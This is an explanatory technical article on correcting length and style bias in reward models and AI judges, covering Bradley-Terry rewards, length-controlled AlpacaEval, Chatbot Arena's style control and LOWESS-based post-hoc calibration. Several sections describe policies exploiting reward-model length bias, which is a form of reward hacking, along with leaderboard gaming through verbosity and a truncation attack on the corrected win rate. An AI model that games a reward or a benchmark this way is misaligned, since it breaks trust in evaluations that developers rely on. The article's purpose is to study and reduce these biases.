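# Removing length and style bias from rewards: regression adjustment after training versus joint training with a bias model

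## Biased rewards and the two ways to correct them

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on judgments about which answers people prefer. People can't read every answer the model produces during this training, so developers build a reward model to score answers in their place. Reward models tend to score long or heavily formatted answers too highly, even when the extra text adds nothing, and a language model trained on those scores learns to produce such answers.

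Researchers correct length and style bias in rewards in two ways. Post-hoc adjustment leaves the trained reward model unchanged, measures how its scores vary with length or formatting, and subtracts that effect. Joint training trains the reward model together with a second component that learns the effect, then discards that component. Both methods target a bias feature, which is a measurable surface property such as the number of words or bold phrases.

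### From preferences to a reward

The raw material is preference data. A labeler, human or AI, reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Training ties that number to the labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from the statistics of paired comparisons:

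$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the labeler chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

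This loss depends only on differences between rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A length effect therefore matters only if it changes the reward gap between shorter and longer answers to the same prompt. The loss also doesn't depend on why a response won, so if longer answers win somewhat more often in the data, a reward model can lower its loss by rewarding length.

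### How developers use a reward

The language model that developers are training is called the policy, written π. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model it started from:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

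KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the policy's probability for an answer is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Because of the exponential, small errors in the reward have large effects on the policy. With β at 0.05, an unearned bonus of 0.1 for a long answer raises its probability relative to a short one about sevenfold. Practical algorithms only approximate this solution, but they shift the policy in the same direction.

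Direct preference optimization, or DPO, optimizes the same objective without the loop of sampling and scoring. It substitutes β log(π/π_ref) for the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Those pairs can come from people or from a reward model, whose biases can then affect the preference labels. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) generated five responses to each of about 60,000 instructions and used reward scores to decide which were preferred. DPO uses only the preference label, not the size of the reward gap, so correcting the reward matters only where it changes which responses are preferred or rejected.

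In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This requires no training. The resulting divergence from the original model is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

Optimizing harder against a reward model exploits more of its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and training smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized against a smaller model, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, the gold score first rose and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also considered the amount of data. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller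 of log M and K. Doubling the preference data therefore raises the useful budget by only about 0.7. Collecting more data is thus a slow way to make a reward safe to optimize, which is a good reason to correct known errors directly.

An AI judge is a language model prompted to compare or grade responses. Developers use judges in place of people to supply preference labels, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots. Developers also use judges to measure results, most often as a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that one model's answers win against another's. A judge biased toward long answers can therefore distort both the training and the test of whether the training worked.

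### How much length matters

The best-known demonstration is by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They ran RLHF on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with three preference datasets: WebGPT (long-form question answering), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (dialogue). Then they replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on an answer's length and peaked at a chosen target. As a control, they sampled eight answers from the starting model before RLHF and kept the longest. AI judges compared each result with the starting model's ordinary answers.

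| Dataset | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward | Win rate of longest of eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as a trained reward model. The last column suggests that the judges' preference for long answers is not the whole explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest-of-eight answers were longer than those from length-only training but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty, which discourages repetitive padding, pushed the policy toward more descriptive text. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reward models of the time added little beyond length than that longer text always wins.

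The preference data alone do not explain how strongly the learned rewards came to depend on length. The labels favor longer responses only mildly: always picking the longer one agrees with them 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and learned reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. It was strongest on WebGPT, where the labels favored length least. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models gave nearly equal rewards to both responses in most training pairs, and that the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favor the longer response.

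Newer reward models are still biased by length, though not always toward longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of a standard benchmark, on grade-school mathematics. For each question they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer more than twice as long. An unbiased reward model should pick either correct answer over the wrong one equally often, but none of the five did. The oldest favored padding. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalized it and so sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

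The direction of a reward model's length bias can depend on the benchmark. Fein and colleagues count Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B among the models that over-correct in mathematics, but on a broader benchmark its scores still rise with length, with a rank correlation of 0.27. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two policies on the same reward model using open-ended prompts, and responses grew by about 10%, counting the models' reasoning text. Singhal and colleagues saw a far larger increase on WebGPT, from 100 to 230 tokens. The 10% growth was also largely unnecessary, since a variant of the training that gave extra credit to shorter good answers cut length by roughly 32% and kept at least 98% of the average quality gain.

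AI judges show a similar spread. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. Ten of the judges chose the longer response more often than the humans did, and the averages across all twelve were 64.9% for judges and 60.2% for humans. On overall quality, this gap was absent when the responses were close in length and reached 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the direction of the bias varies by model family. Some judges favored padded answers, Claude leaned toward shorter ones, and GPT-4o was near neutral.

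A correlation between length and score is not always a bias. The humans in the *PRIMEAPE* comparison also preferred longer responses, and a complete answer often needs more words. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges graded short answers against a rubric, and the median rank correlation between length and score within a question ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. Yet answers from a terse model, at around 230 characters, and a wordy one, at around 520, earned nearly identical average scores of 0.875 and 0.868. Within a question, the longer answers covered more of the rubric, so removing the whole within-question correlation would have penalized complete answers.

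### One equation, two treatments

Both remedies start from the same picture of what a biased score contains. Huang and colleagues write it as a sum:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\big(c(x,y)\big)$$

Here r is the observed reward, q is the quality the developer wants to recover, c is the bias feature, such as length, and b is the bonus or penalty that the scorer attaches to that feature. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in observed reward is the difference in quality plus the bias term b(c₁) − b(c₂), which a correction has to remove.

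Adding any function of length to q and subtracting it from b leaves every observed score unchanged, so the scores alone cannot determine how much is quality and how much is bias. The two approaches use different additional information or assumptions to fix the split.

Post-hoc adjustment relies on a statistical assumption to separate length bias from quality. The developer collects responses that the reward model has already scored and estimates the average score at each length. To compare two responses, the developer subtracts the difference between the average scores at their lengths from the difference between their own scores. (Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a benchmark built on an AI judge, applies a related regression to win rates.) Huang and colleagues justify the subtraction by assuming that true quality differences average out to zero whatever the two lengths are, so any average relation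 between length and score is bias. Where longer answers really are better, this assumption fails and the adjustment removes some of the quality difference along with the bias. Their method calibrated 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor, with no retraining, and it works on any scorer whose outputs the developer can collect.

Joint training corrects the bias earlier, while the reward model is still learning. The developer trains a main expert and a bias component together, adds their outputs, and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the sum. If the bias component already accounts for a longer answer's win, teaching the main expert the same shortcut does little to reduce the loss. The developer therefore needs a way to make the bias component learn the shortcut instead of the main expert. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) combines the two as a product of experts.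 Its bias-only expert is much smaller than the main one and reads input with added noise, so that it can learn little beyond crude patterns. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives one network two outputs, a length output trained to track length and a quality output trained to be uncorrelated with it. When policy training starts, only the main expert, or the quality output in *ODIN*, supplies the reward.

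The choice between the two corrections depends on how well each holds up when a policy is trained to maximize the corrected reward, and on whether an outsider can inspect it. Developers fit either correction on a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution. The policy soon produces answers unlike those, and a length effect estimated on the old answers may be wrong for the new ones. Even a correct estimate may only push the policy toward a related feature such as bullet points, which is called bias substitution. With regression adjustment, a developer can plot the fitted length curve and dispute its shape, whereas joint training leaves its correction in the weights of a network, which are harder to inspect.

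## Removing a length or style effect from judge scores by regression

Two public rankings of language models, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, correct for length by regression. Neither could use joint training, because AlpacaEval's judge is a commercial model that outsiders can't retrain and Chatbot Arena's judges are members of the public. The organizers of both have only a large set of finished verdicts from which to estimate the effect of length.

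### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

AlpacaEval uses 805 fixed instructions that resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The model under test and a baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also running on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage.

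The designers randomized the order of the two answers but left length alone, because humans had shown similar biases in the data they analyzed. That became a problem once AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard, since developers could climb it with wordier models. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, with answers z_m and z_b, the regression is

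$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.

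In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for this pair of models. Tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, so the first few hundred extra words have a much larger effect than the next few hundred. Using tanh fixes the shape of the length effect in advance, whereas the locally weighted regression that Huang and colleagues apply to reward scores estimates the shape from the data.

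The instruction term accounts for some tasks suiting the baseline better than others. If the baseline is especially good at coding, every challenger will do worse on coding questions. The number γ_x measures that difficulty, and ψ measures how closely a given model's results follow it.

Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first run one regression across every model on the leaderboard, with ψ_m − ψ_b held at 1, and keep only the instruction difficulties γ_x. They then hold those difficulties fixed and fit the other three coefficients separately for each model. With 128 models, there are about 103,000 verdicts to fit 1,189 coefficients, which is plenty of data. For smaller leaderboards, they guard against overfitting with cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients.

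Fitting the models separately means that adding a new model doesn't change any published score. Each model also gets its own length coefficient, which depends on that model's answers.

The last step is to set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

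Suppose a model has a model term of −0.3 and a length coefficient of 0.9. On some instruction, the instruction term is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, length contributes 0.9 × 0.76, or about 0.69. The sum is 0.39, which gives a predicted chance of winning of 59.5%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.3 and the chance is 42.6%, so the model was favored only because its answer was longer. Tripling the length difference would raise the predicted chance with the length term included only to 64.5%, because tanh levels off.

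The corrected number still behaves like a win rate. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). So if the model wins 42.6% of the time against the baseline, the baseline wins 57.4% against the model. When a model is compared with itself, every term is zero and the result is 50%. Removing the length term preserves both properties, but dividing a win rate by answer length would break both. The regression could also control for other features, such as the number of lists, as long as their terms change sign when the models are swapped.

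### What the regression estimates

Dubois and colleagues justify the regression with causal inference. The choice of model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the judge's verdict, so length is a mediator. The rest of the model's effect on the verdict comes from everything else about its answers. The regression holds the length difference at zero to estimate the controlled direct effect, which is the change in the judge's preference when the tested model replaces the baseline and length stays equal. The tested model doesn't affect instruction difficulty, and including it only makes the other estimates more precise.

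This reading requires that nothing outside the regression affects both length and the verdict. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that created Chatbot Arena, gives a counterexample in which a step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. A regression that includes length but not the explanation will attribute some of the explanation's effect to length. AlpacaEval can have this problem because it estimates φ by comparing a model's results across instructions. If a model writes more on the questions where it has more to contribute, its φ will be too large.

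The equal-length comparison is also somewhat artificial, because the regression predicts the judge's verdict on answers the model never wrote. If a terse model wrote longer answers, it might add useful content or just padding. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a simplifying assumption.

### How well it works

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues gave the same models different instructions about verbosity. One prompt asked for "as much detail as possible", and another asked the model to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information. A good metric shouldn't change much between prompts, since the model is the same. Each cell in the table gives the win rate before and after the correction.

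| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview (also the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

Dubois and colleagues define gameability as the standard deviation of a model's win rate across the three prompts, relative to the win rate itself. The correction lowered it from about 25% to 10%. Mixtral's score became almost flat across the prompts, but Alpaca's verbose answers still scored about one and a half times as high as its concise ones, as they had before the correction. Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by moving from concise to verbose. Not all of the remaining difference is bias, because a model that tries to be brief may leave out something useful.

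The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Across the 38 models in both rankings, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with so few models the gain could be due to chance (bootstrap p = 0.07). The closer match suggests that AlpacaEval's judge had rewarded length more than the voters did, which fits what Mikhailov and colleagues later found for most of the judges they compared with human annotators. It doesn't show that the length bias is gone, because voters also like long answers and Chatbot Arena's votes weren't corrected for length at the time.

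The adjustment changed some models' rankings considerably. An older GPT-4 version, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. A Mistral model that Snorkel had tuned with DPO and combined with best-of-16 selection wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's. It fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. The models that fell most were open-source models that had gone through RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

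Two simpler corrections already existed. A length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for the instructions where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and one for those where it was shorter. A length-normalized win rate divides the uncontrolled win rate by a logistic function of the average length difference. Dubois and colleagues compared both with their own method. The last column shows how many points a contestant could gain by deliberately truncating weak answers.

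| Metric | Gameability | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gain from truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled win rate | 26% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

Regression does best on correlation and gameability. Length normalization does surprisingly well for such a crude formula and is more robust to truncation than regression, but its output no longer has the properties of a win rate. Length balancing is worse than regression on every criterion.

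### The truncation attack

To attack the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues took a set of GPT-4 answers, left alone those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The altered set had an uncontrolled win rate of 3.7%, about what one would expect when most answers are fragments. Its length-controlled win rate, without any safeguard, was 25.9%.

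In the doctored data, every very short answer loses and the answers of normal length win. The regression can fit this pattern with a favorable model term and a large length coefficient. Setting the length term to zero then amounts to predicting how the model would do if all its answers were like the few good ones. Length balancing does even worse because the normal-length answers, however few, can make up most of the "longer" group and so receive up to half the weight in the final score.

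The safeguard is an extra penalty on φ, the length coefficient, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term first and use length only for what remains. This lowered the doctored score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncontrolled figure, and Dubois and colleagues saw no noticeable effect on honest entries. A stronger penalty would lower the doctored score further but would leave more of the real length bias in the other entries' scores.

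This particular attack was useless for winning. Even the three older GPT-4 versions near the top of the leaderboard had length-controlled win rates between 30.2% and 38.1% with their answers intact. A contestant could give up much less by truncating only the answers that would lose anyway.

This weakness arises because AlpacaEval estimates the judge's length bias separately for each model, using answers that the model's submitter supplies. A regression can separate length from quality only to the extent that the two vary independently, and a submitter can supply answers in which they don't. This can also happen unintentionally. If a model's answers are longer than the baseline's by about the same margin on every question, the length term is nearly constant, and the data can't distinguish the length coefficient from the model's general strength. The penalty then leads the regression to attribute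 the effect to strength, so a uniformly wordy model may keep some of its unearned advantage. A policy in training also controls the length of its own answers, which matters if the corrected score is to serve as a reward. Dubois and colleagues suggested that use but left the testing to others.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, in which each language model has a strength β. In August 2024 LMSYS added style to the same equation:

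$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top Z\big)$$

Z lists four style differences between the answers: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The vector γ holds one coefficient for each. LMSYS estimates γ and the model strengths β in a single regression, then ranks the models by β alone, which amounts to comparing them as if their answers had the same style.

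Before the regression, LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values:

$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

It then rescales the result so that the coefficients are comparable. The division makes differences proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 2% of their combined length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 33%, although both gaps are 20 tokens. Both gaps would count the same in AlpacaEval's formula.

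The two systems also differ in whose data they use to estimate the length effect. Chatbot Arena estimates a single length coefficient for all models from all the votes. One model's answers can therefore do little to distort it, which makes the truncation trick much less effective. But LMSYS has to assume that extra length helps every model equally, whether it consists of worked steps or filler.

Length had by far the largest coefficient in the 2024 data, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time between two equally strong models. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because lists tend to appear in long answers and their coefficient absorbed some of the effect of length.

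These effects were large enough to change the order of the 2024 leaderboard. The table shows the overall rank of five models under each version of the control. Without any control, four of them shared sixth place, because Chatbot Arena gives models the same rank when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
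| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had ranked alongside much larger ones, which puzzled many users, but they lost most of that standing after the adjustment. The shifts were similar on the harder prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first and GPT-4o mini dropped from fourth to eleventh. A version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first in the overall ranking under every control.

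A length or style effect is harder to call a bias in Chatbot Arena than in AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to approximate human preferences, so it is an error if the judge favors length more than people do. Chatbot Arena's votes come from people, some of whom may find a well-formatted answer more useful. LMSYS therefore presented style control as a way to view style and substance separately, and warned that the analysis is observational. It hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting, which would give stronger evidence of their effects than any regression on existing votes.

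### Choosing what to control for

The regression can include any measurable feature, and later versions added more. In April 2025 the project, by then called LMArena, added emoji and tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. Length still had a much larger coefficient (0.238) than a very positive tone (0.029) or emoji (almost exactly zero). Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

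Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but surprisingly, very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. One example of a very negative answer is a reply to the question of when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and it correctly dismisses the question as nonsense. A feature that looks like pure style can carry content, and the regression provides no way to tell when it does.

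Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the data company's leaderboard, which uses regression to control for length, formatting and the time each answer took to load. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat moved into first.

Unexpectedly, users preferred the slower answer. Scale AI suspects that people associate a long wait with careful thought, but allows that the cause may be something it didn't measure. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it answers, from second place to seventh. Scale AI also found that thinking versions did better on difficult prompts. If the extra reasoning improved some of this model's answers, then part of its drop in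 rank is a penalty for those improvements.

### How Arena uses the regression in 2026

Arena, the company that now runs the rankings, uses style control as a standard part of its method. According to its *FAQ*, one reason it uses the Bradley-Terry model is that such features are easy to add. The full leaderboard history that Arena released in 2026 includes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

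According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without a style correction, by default in August 2025. Style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and Arena wanted to study the difference first. For ordinary chat, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found fairly stable style coefficients between April and July 2025.

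In 2026 Arena extended the same technique to biases unrelated to style. Since March it has turned 10% of its one-on-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Votes from these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, so that the coefficients on these terms absorb the advantage instead of the model strengths.

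The organization effect is another case where bias and performance are hard to separate. In the 2025 data, Gemini models did worse as conversations went on, but LMArena found that the decline was much smaller when the preceding answer came from another Gemini model. Gemini models may really write better when they continue text like their own. Removing that advantage from a ranking still makes sense, because it doesn't reflect better performance in general.

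Corrections of this size matter more now that the leading models score so closely. In Arena's text ranking of 427 models on November 22, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493 (Arena, 2026). On Arena's Elo scale, the length coefficient from 2024 would be worth about 43 points for an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, more than the 34 points between first and fifteenth place.

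## Subtracting a fitted bias curve from a reward model's scores

AlpacaEval's regression can't correct a reward model used in training, because it requires data on which language model wrote each answer and which instruction the answer responds to. In training, a developer may have only a list of responses with their lengths and scores. The methods below correct a finished reward model using that list or the reward model's internal activations.

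### The fixed length penalty

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every character:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here |y| is the number of characters in the response. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) used this penalty to score training data for a policy. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers and scored higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval but lower on another chat benchmark. Later work copied the paper's coefficient of α = 0.001, which subtracts one point per 1,000 characters.

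One coefficient can't suit every reward model, because their scores are on different scales. In Fein and colleagues' results on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models, good responses outscore bad ones by an average of 10.7 points on Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and 2.8 points on a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI. A one-point penalty is therefore about 9% of the average gap on the first model and 36% on the second. An older model built on DeBERTa gives both good and bad responses an average score of about 0.51, so a one-point penalty would probably outweigh everything else in its scores.

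Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank the language models on AlpacaEval, and found that the penalty could overcorrect or undercorrect. It lowered the rank correlation between internlm2-7b-reward's ranking and the length-controlled leaderboard from 0.893 to 0.718. It hardly changed the correlation for Eurus-RM-7b (0.868 to 0.869), although this model was the most sensitive of the eight to prompts asking for longer or shorter answers.

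The right coefficient also depends on how much the responses differ in length. About 80% of the response pairs that Huang and colleagues used for DPO differ by less than 600 characters, but only about 40% of the AlpacaEval pairs do. The same coefficient therefore has a much larger effect on AlpacaEval. Because the penalty always favors shorter answers, it increases the bias of a reward model that already prefers them.

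### The assumptions behind calibration

Huang and colleagues' method, post-hoc reward calibration, replaces the fixed coefficient with a curve estimated from the reward model's own scores. It models the score as r = q + b(c), where q is quality, b(c) is bias, and the feature c is length in characters. Huang and colleagues make three assumptions that let them estimate b from the average score at each length.

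- **Independence.** Among pairs with any two given lengths, the average difference in true quality is zero: $\mathbb{E}[q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2) \mid c_1, c_2] = 0$.
- **Sufficient density.** The data contain enough responses near every length to estimate an average there.
- **Slow variation.** The bias changes gradually with length, so |b(c₁) − b(c₂)| is at most some constant times |c₁ − c₂|. Responses of 1,790 and 1,810 characters can then help estimate the bias at 1,800.

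More data can fix a lack of density but not a dependence between answer quality and a feature such as length. On mathematics problems in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of answers to 0.13 for answers that hit the length limit, but accuracy fell about as much, from 0.92 to 0.14. Subtracting the whole trend would have removed mostly correct judgments.

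### Fitting the curve

The simpler version of the method uses a local mean. It estimates the typical score at 1,800 characters by averaging the scores of all responses in a window of d characters on either side of that length. The average is unstable if d is too small, because the window contains too few responses, but a large d averages away real changes in the bias. Huang and colleagues chose d by intuition, setting it to a quarter of the average length difference between paired responses. They leave a pair uncorrected if fewer than ten responses fall within the window.

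The main version uses LOWESS, a standard method for drawing a smooth curve through a scatterplot. It estimates the curve at a given length as follows:

1. Take the fraction f of all responses whose lengths are closest to the target. This fraction is the bandwidth.
2. Give each of these responses the weight $(1 - (d_j/d_{\max})^3)^3$, where d_j is its distance from the target length and d_max is the largest distance in the group. A response halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67, and one 90% of the way there gets 0.02.
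3. Fit a straight line to score against length, using these weights, and read off its value at the target length.
4. After doing this for every response, measure how far each score lies from the curve. Multiply the response's weight by $(1 - (e_j/6s)^2)^2$, where e_j is that distance and s is the median distance. A response more than 6s away gets no weight at all.
5. Fit the lines again with the new weights, and repeat the reweighting three times in total.

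The reweighting keeps a few responses with extreme scores from distorting the curve. Fitting a line instead of taking an average also lets the bias rise or fall within each neighborhood.

Huang and colleagues used a bandwidth of one third for the roughly 300,000 responses in their DPO experiment. They raised it to 0.9 for RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, because it has only 5,970 responses and few at some lengths. Each line is then fitted to nearly the whole dataset, so the curve can bend only gently. The choice of bandwidth had little effect on the mean gain on RewardBench, which stayed between 2.7 and 3.0 points across bandwidths from 0.1 to 1.0. However, wider bandwidths reduced the worst loss for any single model from about 2.5 points to 1.0.

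### The subtraction

Writing $\hat{r}(c)$ for the height of the curve at length c, the corrected margin between two responses is

$$\Delta' = \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) - \big(\hat{r}(c_1) - \hat{r}(c_2)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model gives 2.4 to an answer of 1,800 characters and 1.9 to an answer of 900. The fitted curve, which gives the typical score at each length, is 2.1 at 1,800 characters and 1.2 at 900, so the extra length usually adds 0.9 points. Subtracting the curve leaves 0.3 for the longer answer and 0.7 for the shorter one. The longer answer's margin changes from 0.5 to −0.4, so the shorter answer now ranks higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the longer answer's chance of winning drops from 62% to 40%.

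A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character would also have subtracted 0.9 here, because the curve happens to rise by 0.001 per character between these two lengths. But if a second reward model gave scores twice as large, the raw margin would be 1.0 and the curve would rise by 1.8 between the two lengths. Calibration would then give a margin of −0.8 and still flip the preference, whereas the fixed penalty would leave the longer answer ahead by 0.1. If the curve levels off beyond 2,000 characters, calibration subtracts nothing more for extra length, but the fixed penalty keeps growing.

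### Results on fixed data

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and its score is the average accuracy over chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning questions. Huang and colleagues corrected 33 reward models from its public leaderboard. The last column of the table gives the average absolute rank correlation between a response's length and the reward model's score, which was 0.293 before correction.

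| Correction | Average gain | Largest gain | Largest loss | Length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 2.18 | 5.97 | 1.76 | 0.209 |
| Local mean | 2.29 | 8.34 | 2.73 | 0.039 |
| LOWESS | 2.93 | 9.01 | 1.03 | 0.023 |
| Penalty, then LOWESS | 3.11 | 9.22 | 1.02 | 0.023 |

LOWESS lowered the scores of only five of the 33 models. With the penalty added, nine reward models passed GPT-4 Turbo's score of 85.1. The extra gain from combining LOWESS with the penalty is puzzling. A locally fitted line absorbs any straight-line penalty applied beforehand, so the two versions should in theory give identical results. 2.93 is therefore a safer estimate than the often-quoted 3.11.

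RewardBench also favors corrections that reduce the reward for length. A rule that always picks the shorter response scores 60% overall and 90% on the hard chat questions, so the independence assumption doesn't hold for these data. The best average gain, 3.14 points, came when Huang and colleagues multiplied the curve by 1.4 before subtracting it, which left the reward models with a slight preference for short answers. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the benchmark's composition, and a developer with different prompts might not get all of it.

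The drop in length correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because Huang and colleagues measured it on the same responses they used to fit the curve. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of correction passes such a check by construction. The fixed penalty's failure on this check is more informative because it shows how badly one coefficient fits 33 models.

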